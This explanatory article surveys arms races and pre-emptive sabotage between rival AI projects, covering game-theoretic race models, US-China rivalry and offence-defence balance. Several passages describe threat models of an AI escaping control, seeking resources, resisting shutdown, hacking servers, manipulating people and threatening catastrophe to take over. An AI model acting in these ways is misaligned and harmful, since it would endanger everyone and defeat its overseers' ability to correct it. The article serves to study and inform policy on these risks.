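# Arms Races and Pre-emptive Sabotage Between Rival Advanced AI Projects

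## Rival AI projects and the fear of falling behind

An AI arms race is a competition in which companies or states hurry to build more capable artificial intelligence because each worries about what will happen if a rival builds it first. A handful of American firms are now in such a race, as are, more loosely, the United States and China. Some writers expect the winner to become far more powerful than everyone else. A government that believes this has reason to speed up its own side's work and spy on its rival's, and it may start to consider whether it could sabotage the rival project before it succeeds.

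### The rivals in late 2026

American companies are some months ahead of Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) observes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are all openly trying to build AI that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that thinks such systems will probably kill everyone.

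The US and Chinese governments are also part of this rivalry. In September 2026, a reporter asked President Donald Trump whether the industry should slow down or face tighter rules. He answered that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, according to Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

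The US and Chinese governments held no official AI talks after 2024, when they declared that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons, according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026), which the website ChinaTechNews carried in September. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to resume talks. American officials wanted at least one round before Xi's visit to the United States, planned for 24 September, mainly to set up a working group of technical experts with the authority to negotiate. After many delays, AI became one item in a pre-summit meeting on trade and other matters. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thought a deal should be easy and said it was "like a one-page document."

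### What each side is afraid of

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people. Superintelligence means AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Much of the fear of falling behind depends on how long the step from AGI to superintelligence would take, which is unknown.

The step might be short because of a feedback loop. AI systems now help human researchers build the next generation of AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, define an intelligence recursion as a process in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. Each generation might then shorten the wait for the next. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a later defence of their argument, treats this recursion as the most plausible path to dominance through AI and distinguishes it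 from the AI-assisted research that companies already do. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see less of a gap and think the heavy use of AI coding agents in AI engineering is arguably an early stage of the loop.

Forecasts of when advanced AI might arrive differ widely. A 2023 survey of 2,778 experts put even odds on AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Rendall and colleagues report that estimates have since shortened quickly and that many people now expect AGI within a decade. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) also contains differing forecasts. Miles Brundage forecasts that AI will be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, does not expect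 AGI before the 2030s and expects economies and armies to take more than a few years after that to absorb it.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on every rival, including nuclear-armed ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the phrase in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which also shows why even a modest lead might be enough. Suppose a project takes nine months to get from human-level AI to a system that does most of the work of improving itself, and only three more months to reach superintelligence. A rival that reaches human-level AI six months after the leader will still be three months short of that self-improving system when the leader reaches superintelligence. The rival is still only six months behind, but its AI is now far less capable than the leader's.

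What would the leader actually do with it? Mueller lists four powers that enthusiasts have attributed to AGI:

- military and cyber weapons that others cannot defend against
- defences good enough to stop a large nuclear strike
- explosive economic growth
- tools of persuasion strong enough to reprogram a rival's politics

These scenarios are hypothetical. In the same collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not let anyone disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, because the defender can hide, randomise and multiply its weapons, and the attacker can never rehearse the strike. If Fearon is right, a lead in AI gives much less coercive power over China or the United States than the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" suggests. Mueller in effect replies that leaders act on what they believe the technology will do, and they may believe the enthusiasts.

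A state that watches a rival approach superintelligence has reason to fear that the rival will keep control of the system and dictate terms to everyone else. Promises do little to ease that fear. According to AI Frontiers, an American promise to use a superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

The other outcome is that the rival loses control of its AI. Developers train AI systems largely by rewarding the behaviour they want, which shapes what a system does but leaves them mostly unsure why it does it. A system that behaved well in training might pursue some other goal afterwards, and almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with no one able to switch the system off. Barnett and Scher consider loss of control the default result of building superintelligence soon. Rendall and colleagues are more cautious and quote the researcher Rose Hadshar,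 who found it hard to be extremely confident either that the danger is large or that it is absent.

Building advanced AI first seems to protect a country from a rival that would keep control of its own system and use it to dominate others. It does not protect against a runaway system, which would threaten Washington and Beijing alike wherever it was built, and racing probably makes a runaway system more likely. Hendrycks and colleagues suspect that officials would gamble anyway. They recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that a government might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if falling behind seemed worse. Much of sabotage's appeal is that it seems to address both fears, since a system that is never finished can neither be used to dominate anyone nor escape control.

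### The security dilemma, first strikes and deterrence

Scholars of international relations have long studied the security dilemma, in which the steps one side takes to protect itself frighten the other into taking steps of its own, even if neither wants a fight. If the United States builds an AI that can break into hostile networks to stop attacks on its data centres, China sees a tool for breaking into its own networks.

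Several features of AI make the problem worse. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI can't be counted the way missiles can, so two governments may look at the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions about who is ahead. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, add that civilian and military uses of AI are often functionally identical. Sarah Kreps thinks the uncertain period before AGI is the dangerous one, and that a faster, more open race might be more stable because each side would know where it stood. Brundage disagrees. He thinks speed itself is the hazard because competitors in a hurry cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's remedy also depends on rivals staying open while they race, and competition gives them strong reasons to become secretive.

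A frightened state may consider attacking first, either preventively or pre-emptively. A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming dangerous later, as when American officials in the 1960s considered destroying China's young nuclear programme. A pre-emptive attack is aimed at a rival thought to be about to strike or to succeed, and the textbook case is Israel's raid on Egyptian airfields in June 1967. Mueller notes that a pre-emptive war may be legal, while a preventive one usually is not. Many writers on AI use "pre-emptive" for both. This is partly excusable, because recursive self-improvement might take a project from unremarkable to dominant within months, and a state that waited for proof of imminent success could act too late.

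Mueller points out that preventive attack could appeal to a state that already had AGI and wanted to keep its advantage, as well as to a laggard. The laggard therefore has reason to fear being attacked, which makes the dilemma worse.

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act. Deterrence by denial makes the act likely to fail. For example, a company might spread its training and backups over many sites so that no single attack would set it back far. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm beyond the failure itself, as when a government warns that it will answer any sabotage of its laboratories with strikes on the saboteur's power grid. Denial works only if an attacker loses something by trying, Mueller observes, and some ways of attacking an AI project take very little money or effort. Punishment requires knowing whom to punish, and a quiet cyberattack may leave no clear culprit.

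### How the idea developed

The idea of attacking a rival before it acquires a decisive weapon predates modern AI. Soon after the Second World War, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war to keep it from building one.

Bostrom applied this line of thinking to AI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which asks how large a lead the front-runner might gain. It says that a powerful state unable to acquire a foreign project might destroy it, especially if the host country lacked an effective deterrent. The book also describes a "race dynamic" in which competing projects sacrifice safety for a better chance of winning. *Superintelligence 28*, a guide that an online reading group used in 2015, includes an early objection from Brundage, who thought the simple arms-race model was probably too crude to fit reality.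 He suggested that safety and capability might support each other if customers rewarded careful firms or if useful AI depended on long cooperation with people. Ten years later, he was among those warning about unrestrained competition.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made a different argument for force in a March 2023 article for TIME, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He called for a worldwide limit on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI, with no exception for governments or militaries. He wrote that countries should track every graphics processor sold and be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Readers have often remembered the airstrike without its context. Yudkowsky wanted force to uphold a ban that applied to every country, including the one carrying out the strike, and in the same passage he called anyone who talked of arms races a fool.

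American policy debate was moving the other way. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the United States to compete hard for a lead, part of which it could later give up to work on safety. That autumn the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner's plan seems to assume China would not respond as the United States pulled ahead.

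In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. The paper proposed that states deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening sabotage, which it called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Within two months, Barnett and Scher had included "Threat of Sabotage" among four scenarios for the world's response to advanced AI. They rated the risk of war as high both in this scenario and in one where the United States runs a national AI project, but rated the risk of losing control of AI as lower under the threat of sabotage.

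### Is there really a race?

Some scholars attribute much of the fear of falling behind to a story about a race with China. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy at Cambridge, concludes that this story, in which China is racing America to superintelligence and lasting dominance, is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues largely agree. They see little of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and they find that China, at least in public, neither talks nor behaves as though it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which gain from light regulation and know more about their products than the officials they lobby. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, for example, has called for measures that speed up American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals". Washington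 has also been inconsistent, allowing Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

The case is a good one, but a claim can be true even if a company profits from it, and a government with a secret programme would also look calm in public. Chinese denials call for as much scepticism as American alarm. The experts whom Chen quotes blame Washington's anxieties for the confrontation, as one would expect in a state newspaper. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) sums up the position in its headline, which says that each country sees the other as the problem.

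The disagreement is partly over the word "race". American companies are clearly competing with one another and Chinese developers are trying to catch up with them, but there is little public evidence that the Chinese state is deliberately pursuing superintelligence. Mueller suggests that Beijing may prefer to be a "fast follower", letting the Americans reach AGI first and expecting to put it to better use. If so, China would want to steal American research and would have little reason to destroy it.

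Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the American claim of a race becomes widely accepted.

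## How competition lowers spending on safety

Brundage's worry that competitors in a hurry cut corners on safety predates the current race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) expresses this worry in a model simple enough to solve by hand, and much of the later work on AI races extends or disputes that model.

Several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, a number representing its skill and resources, and picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its performance is its capability minus its safety level. Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the speed or capability that a project gives up to make its AI safe. The team with the highest performance builds its AI first, and that team's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails,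 the failure is a disaster for everyone.

A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it places on a rival's safe victory depends on enmity, which is how much the team minds losing to that rival. At enmity 0, the team does not care who wins. At enmity 0.5, a rival's safe victory is worth 0.5 to the team, and at enmity 1 it is as bad as a disaster.

### Why a small lead leaves little room for caution

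When two teams know each other's capability, the laggard can still win by cutting its precautions far enough below the leader's to make up for the gap in capability. If the leader's safety level is s, its lead is d and the enmity between the teams is e, the laggard must set its own safety just below s − d to overtake. That level is also its chance of a safe victory, so the expected value of overtaking is about s − d. If the laggard concedes, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the laggard's expected value is s(1 − e). Overtaking is the better choice when s − d > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > d/e.

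The leader therefore loses the race if it is more careful than d/e, its lead divided by the enmity, and being less careful would only add danger. So it sets its safety level at d/e, or at 1 if d/e is greater than 1.

Suppose the lead is 0.2 and the enmity is 0.5. The leader's safety level is then 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the laggard could win with a safety level just under 0.3. Its expected payoff would then be almost 0.3, compared with 0.25 if it conceded. If the enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety level drops to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%, even though neither team is less competent.

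Competition leaves both teams worse off. If the laggard in the first case could promise not to overtake, and the leader believed it, the leader could take every precaution. The teams would then get 1 and 0.5 instead of 0.4 and 0.2.

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula but show little of the working. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) derives it as a special case of a broader model. The paper also gives the laggard's safety level, which is the leader's multiplied by 1 − e. In the first example, the laggard's level is 0.2, just low enough that the leader would lose by being any more careful.

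In the model, the leader can choose full safety if its lead is as large as the enmity between the teams. This is the best case for Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of a lead on safety. But the model holds capabilities fixed, so the laggard cannot respond by spending more or stealing the leader's work. The teams also cannot attack each other.

### More rivals, and more knowledge of them

For the general case, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and some maximum. When the maximum is high, capability usually decides the race, because a team can gain at most 1 by dropping its precautions. They then vary what the teams know. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas for some example values.

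| What each team knows | Two teams, maximum capability 2, enmity 1 | Five teams, maximum capability 2, enmity 1 | Two teams, maximum capability 0.5, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 78% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger, because the leader in a crowded field tends to have a close rival. But if skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability, adding teams can reduce the danger, because a larger field is likely to have a strong winner, and a team that knows it is strong takes fewer risks. With a maximum capability of 5 and enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the danger from 3% to about 1%.

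*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed. Past a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

Risk is lowest in every column of the table when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because a team then cannot tell whether cutting corners would win it the race or ruin a victory it would have had anyway. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners only if it is weak, so the winner is reckless only when all the teams are weak. When everyone's capability is public, even a strong team cuts corners if its rival is close. Races between two closely matched strong teams are fairly common, so public knowledge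 is the most dangerous setting in the first column. In the last column, where enmity and maximum capability are both low, it is more dangerous for teams to know only their own capability.

If this is right, openness about progress and good spying could both make a bitter race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues draw roughly that conclusion, but add that secrecy also makes it harder for teams to trust each other enough to reach an agreement.

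### Adding luck

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong and colleagues assume that the best performer always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck in their model of two states competing for a dangerous military technology. A parameter called decisiveness sets how reliably better performance wins. A state with a performance lead of 0.2 wins about 55% of the time at decisiveness 1 and about 88% at decisiveness 10. As decisiveness grows without limit, luck disappears and the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues.

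The effect of sharing information about capabilities depends on how much luck affects the race. In a simulation with a maximum capability of 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of every state's capability is more dangerous than each state knowing only its own when decisiveness is above about 6, meaning that chance plays a smaller part. Below that, public knowledge is safer. Two states that know they are equally capable cut corners because a tiny reduction in safety might decide the race. As chance plays a larger part, that reduction helps them less, so both quickly become more careful. States that know only their own capability adjust more slowly. At any level of decisiveness, it is at least as safe for states not to know even their own capability as to know only their own, but no government could arrange this.

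Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments understood much better what building a bomb would take. The United States spent heavily on the project, and in 1945 it went ahead with the first test even though the physicist Edward Teller and some colleagues still worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

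Private information did harm in the missile race of the 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, so the United States rushed to build its own. In 1961 it discovered that the Soviet Union had 4, while it had 40. These cases fit the model, but its creators chose them to illustrate it, so they are weak evidence that it is correct.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology is an iteration of an existing one. AI companies mostly make progress by enlarging and refining systems they already have, which would put the current AI race towards the end where public knowledge is dangerous. This is a guess, and a research breakthrough by a smaller laboratory would count against it.

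In another of their extensions, the loser's own tests can also cause a disaster. Each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so it spends less on safety.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) examine when a country would race at all, rather than what safety level it would choose once a race had begun. Two countries choose once, at the same time, between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that neglects risk. Exactly one of them will build AGI. That country gets A and the other gets B, and if either accelerated, each loses c, the shared harm from a possible catastrophe. If both choose the same strategy, they have equal chances of building AGI. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, which is less than half.

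Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is one quarter. A country's expected payoffs are then as follows.

| What the countries do | Payoff if c = 1 | Payoff if c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay at baseline | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates alone | 7 | 5 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |
| Only its rival accelerates | 3 | 1 |

When c is 1, each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does. Both therefore accelerate and get 5 each, although they would have got 6 each if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. In general, accelerating is the better choice whatever the rival does if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. This product, which equals 2 here, is what a country gains by accelerating when its rival does not, before subtracting c for the added danger.

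When c is 3, a country whose rival holds back prefers to hold back too. Mutual restraint is now an equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by changing its choice alone. Mutual acceleration is still an equilibrium, because a country whose rival accelerates loses c either way and can improve its chance of winning by accelerating too.

Players in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma can sustain cooperation if the game repeats, because they can punish each other in later rounds. AGI complicates this, since its arrival ends the game. Abraham and colleagues suppose that in each round AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and that the countries meanwhile earn returns from lesser AI. Both might then follow a "grim trigger" strategy, in which each stays at baseline until the other accelerates, then accelerates forever. This sustains restraint if p is close enough to 1 and mutual restraint earns more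 per round than mutual acceleration. If AGI seems likely to arrive soon, the countries have little time left to punish each other and are more tempted to accelerate to get it first. The strategy also requires each country to notice when its rival accelerates, which depends partly on what intelligence services can find out.

### The stag hunt objection

Several writers deny that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, arguing mainly that a reckless victory may be worth nothing to the winner. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, models two sides that can either build superintelligence or pause. If both pause, each gets 0. A side that builds alone gains W if it keeps control of its system and loses D if it does not. If the chance of losing control is q, building alone has an expected value of (1 − q)W − qD, which is negative when q is greater than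 W/(W + D). That threshold is 10% if D is nine times W and 50% if the two are equal.

Above the threshold, the race is a stag hunt. In that game, two hunters can catch a stag only if they cooperate, while each can catch a rabbit alone, so each wants to hunt the stag if the other will. In the race, mutual pausing becomes an equilibrium, and both sides prefer it to mutual building. Raising c from 1 to 3 made the same change in the RAND example.

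*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Someone asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

The objection shows that an agreement is possible, but not that one is likely. In the RAND example with c = 3, a country does better by holding back only if it thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that its rival will do the same. The two sides must also roughly agree on how great the danger is. If one government puts the risk at 20% and the other at 1%, the second may still prefer to build whatever its rival does, and the first will then build too.

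The threshold depends on values that nobody can measure. One reader of the essay pointed out that an individual leader might see superintelligence as a chance to escape ageing and death, which would make W very large.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also reject the prisoner's dilemma, and argue that a country can influence whether its opponent races. They concede that racing may be warranted against an opponent that is certain to race. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, thinks countries do face such an opponent. On this view, the RAND report describes the moment before a race begins. Because a catastrophe would hurt both sides equally whoever caused it, its size no longer affects the decision once a rival is accelerating, and no amount of danger makes either side wait.

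Tan's conclusion depends on the harsh assumptions that the loser of the race gets almost nothing and that the chance of ruin is the same whether or not a second country joins. If a second reckless project increases that chance, staying out has some value.

### Rivals that can watch each other and slow down

A country or company can change its pace in response to its rival, which one-off games leave out. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously adjust their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible whenever the more capable firm's AI is ahead of safety research. A leader that slows down therefore reduces the danger even if its rival does not slow down, at least until the rival catches up.

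The outcome depends on how the risk of disaster compares with the profits a firm gives up by slowing down. Let a firm's own progress raise its profits at rate a, let its rival's progress lower them at rate b, and let safety research move at a fraction g of the firms' top speed. If the effective rate of disaster is below (1 − g)(a − b), the firms cannot sustain a slowdown and racing is an equilibrium. If the rate is above (1 − g)a, keeping pace with safety research is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not. Between these cutoffs, either equilibrium is possible. Faster safety research makes the technology safer and also lowers both cutoffs, which makes restraint easier to sustain.

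Openness between rivals mostly helps safety, because a firm that can hide its progress until it releases a product can build a lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more attractive. *Racing to the Precipice* reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about openness because its teams choose once and cannot react to what they learn. *Racing to Ruin*, in which a firm that stops can never restart, also includes a case where better monitoring hurts. A firm that will quickly see its rival stop has a reason to let the rival stop first, and if both firms wait, neither stops.

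In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested whether people behave as these models predict by having 338 people play a race in pairs. A safe move took a player forward one step. An unsafe move took the player forward one and a half steps and paid more, but it raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference.

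Players were considerably more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had just done so. There is weaker evidence for the effect in the paper's title, that being ahead made players more careful. This effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest models. The researchers looked for both patterns only after their original predictions had failed. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks, so the experiment does not test whether people hold back when a disaster would ruin both sides.

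## Whether a safety-minded AI could hold off a hostile rival

Suppose one developer takes the time to make its AI safe and a rival does not. The rival's AI then escapes control, or its owners turn it against everyone else. Some people hope that the careful developer's AI could contain the threat. That would depend on how much compute and money each side has, how fast each side's AI improves, whether attack takes fewer resources than defence, and what the safe AI refuses to do.

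### Copying the hostile AI

The main argument for optimism is about resources. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) supposes that unaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers did not intend, controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the rest. Drawing on work by the AI researcher Jessica Taylor, he divides the people into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI, each should end up with about as much influence as the AI, leaving people with 99% of the total.

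The argument depends on what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption, that whatever an unaligned AI can do to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people can do something equivalent. The name comes from a mathematical proof about board games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a strategy that guaranteed a win, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy, so the second player can't have one. In Christiano's version, if an unaligned AI makes a fortune on the stock market, an aligned one can trade in the same way and pay the profits to its owners. The owners don't need to have decided what they ultimately want, because money and computers are useful for almost anything.

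A majority can copy a minority's strategy more easily than the reverse. For example, an unaligned AI might do business only with partners who share its goals. People could do the same and would have far more partners to choose from.

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. He thinks the most important is that people might learn to build very capable AI without learning to align it. If every very capable AI ended up wanting to fill the universe with paperclips, building one would be a good strategy only for someone who wanted paperclips.

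Several of the other failures involve threats. A hostile AI could threaten to release an engineered plague, and its opponents could not make the same threat because a plague does not harm software. The AI would have other weaknesses, such as its need for chips and electricity. A group with 1% of the world's resources could also threaten to destroy everything unless it got half. Those with the other 99% could not credibly make the same threat, because they want the world to survive. Christiano has no firm view on how serious this problem is. He worries less about recklessness, where one side takes risks that a careful side will not, because he thinks it is much easier to cause extinction on purpose than by accident.

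An AI that takes its goals from a living person is also vulnerable because an attacker can kill that person or change their mind. The safest remedy is for the person to cut themselves off from almost everyone else, which few people would accept. People also want things other than long-term influence. If a hostile AI spends everything it has on gaining influence while people spend a tenth of what they have, the AI's share of influence rises from 1% to about 9%.

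Christiano concludes that the assumption "isn't really true" but is close enough to act on. He adds that a majority need not copy a dangerous minority, because it can stop the minority instead. His readers were less confident. Of the 23 who gave a probability that the assumption is a good enough approximation, 18 put it below 50%, and the median was 28%.

The argument's starting assumption, a 99-to-1 split of resources, may be its weakest part when applied to rival AI projects. The leading American and Chinese developers are much closer in resources than that. One commenter on the essay also found it hard to see how people would come to hold 99%, since the usual fear is that developers will deploy AI without having solved alignment, in which case unaligned AIs would probably get most of the resources.

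Another commenter, Wei Dai, questioned whether an aligned AI could copy a rival's strategy well even with equal resources. Developers often want a safe AI to be corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and respects what its user currently wants. But users make mistakes and may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to approve it, so a corrigible AI could lose to a rival that doesn't defer to anyone.

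Christiano replied that a user could give a broad instruction, such as acquiring influence and keeping the user in control of it. Dai answered that Christiano had earlier described corrigible AIs as following much narrower wishes, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday. Christiano doubted that this ambiguity hid an important problem. Still, choosing between the two kinds of instruction is difficult, because an AI limited to narrow tasks is easier to trust but unlikely to outmanoeuvre a hostile one, while an AI told to gain influence is harder to check.

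### Law, consent and caution

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gave Christiano's assumption a 20% chance. His 2022 essay *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* argues that law, ordinary caution and the need for other people's consent would hamper defenders, while an AI that has escaped control can ignore all three.

*AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world*, by the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, examines such handicaps in more detail. A hostile AI could spread to any server it can hack, pay helpers with stolen money and manipulate people. A security company's AI could protect its clients' machines but would have little right to enter anyone else's. A police AI would have wider powers, but only within its own country and only after someone had broken the law, so it could not stop a legal takeover. An army or secret service could act abroad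 but would risk starting a war.

The owner of a hostile AI might also refuse to let a safety-minded AI stop it. If the hostile AI has escaped, its owner will probably welcome help. But the owner may not believe that it is dangerous, or may want it to take over because they think it would run the world better. In either case, perhaps only a police AI could step in, and only if the hostile AI was breaking the law.

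Defenders would have some advantages, including legitimate funds, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities. Governments could also loosen the rules, as they often do in wartime. The Observatory warns that looser rules could be dangerous in themselves, and hard to pass unless the public already understood the threat.

The Observatory recommends several layers of defence, so that one layer catches what another misses. If an attack must get past three independent layers that each miss a tenth of attacks, one attack in a thousand succeeds. But an attacker can choose its route. If it could also take over by releasing a new pathogen, and only one such layer protected against that, one attempt in ten would succeed, however strong the other defences were.

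The philosopher Toby Ord, whom the Observatory quotes, suggests that a hostile AI facing replacement within months may have to attack as soon as it has any chance of winning, rather than wait until it is sure. Defenders would then get little warning but would face a weaker opponent. A commenter on the Observatory's post thought that defences of this kind could buy months or years of safety against AGI but would not hold against a superintelligence that could invent new methods of attack. The Observatory considers the outcome uncertain.

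### When more spending favours the defender

The offence–defence balance is how many resources an attacker needs to succeed, compared with a defender. It varies by type of conflict, and The Course Correct's *You don't understand the offense-defense balance, pt. 1* calls the belief in a single balance the most important misconception on the subject. An AI could be very good at protecting computer networks and still be unable to stop an engineered biological virus.

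The balance between attack and defense can also shift as both sides invest more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, built simple models of hacking and of ground invasion. In both, extra investment by the two sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

The hacking model is about zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows of and the defender does not. Suppose a system has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender finds and fixes D, also at random. On average, the attacker can still use A × (1 − D/N) of the flaws it found. The table applies this formula to a system with 100 flaws.

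| Flaws the defender finds | Usable flaws for an attacker who makes the same effort | Usable flaws for an attacker who makes a quarter of the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 2.3 |
| 50 | 25 | 6.3 |
| 90 | 9 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

When both sides have found few of the flaws, they have mostly found different ones, so more searching by both sides gives the attacker more flaws to exploit. Once the defender has found more than half of the flaws, the attacker increasingly finds ones the defender has already fixed.

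As the last column shows, a fourfold advantage cuts the number of flaws the attacker gets to a quarter, which may still be too many if one is enough to break in. A defender is only really safe once it has found almost all the flaws. To expect a single usable flaw, the attacker must find 2 when the defender has found 50, and 10 when the defender has found 90.

A safety-minded project has a reason to want AI that is extremely good at finding software flaws, even if its rival has the same tools. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defenders would benefit decisively from tools that find most flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones. Defenders would also benefit if everyone's tools tended to find the same flaws.

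The basic model assumes that no new flaws appear and that each flaw is fixed as soon as it is found. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the optimistic result also depends on companies investing in defence. A safe AI might find every flaw in a hospital's software and still have to wait for the hospital to install the fixes.

In the invasion model, the defender spreads its army along a border, while the attacker masses its forces at a few points and needs a local advantage of, say, two to one to break through. Suppose there are ten points to attack, and one unit is the largest force that can usefully fit at one point. If each army has 2 units, 1.2 of the attacker's units get through. If each has 5, none do, because the attacker cannot fit enough troops at any point to overcome the defenders there. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that Germany's invasion of France in 1940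 is a real example. The French fortifications did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and the Germans went round them. If both countries had spent twice as much, France might have done better.

James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, also expects AGI to favour defenders in conventional war once more than one country has it, because advancing troops expose themselves to better sensors and more accurate fire. But he allows that a country able to find every intrusion in its own networks while disabling its enemy's communications might gain a large advantage, at least for a while.

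Extra investment eventually favours the defender only if the defender can cover nearly every route of attack and has the advantage wherever it is present. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that defence against drone swarms may meet these conditions but that missile defence probably does not.

Biology may not meet these conditions either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage there and that AI may increase it. A better model might not help the defender. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a very capable protein-predicting model that cannot easily find a cure for a toxic agent developed by a somewhat weaker one. The paper adds that a lead helps least when a field approaches a performance ceiling, because the leader then performs little or no better than its rivals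 and safety depends on whether the technology favours attack or defence.

### How long a lead lasts

Bostrom's example of two projects six months apart shows that a lead is worth more when progress is faster. If capability doubles every 12 months, the project six months ahead has an AI about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. The ratio is 4 if capability doubles every three months, and 64 if it doubles every month.

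An alignment tax, the slowdown caused by safety work, shrinks a careful project's lead. Suppose the rival's capability doubles every 3 months and the careful project is six months ahead, or two doublings. If safety work means the careful project's capability doubles only every 3.75 months, it completes four doublings in 15 months while the rival completes five. It loses one doubling of its lead every 15 months, so the rival catches up after 30 months.

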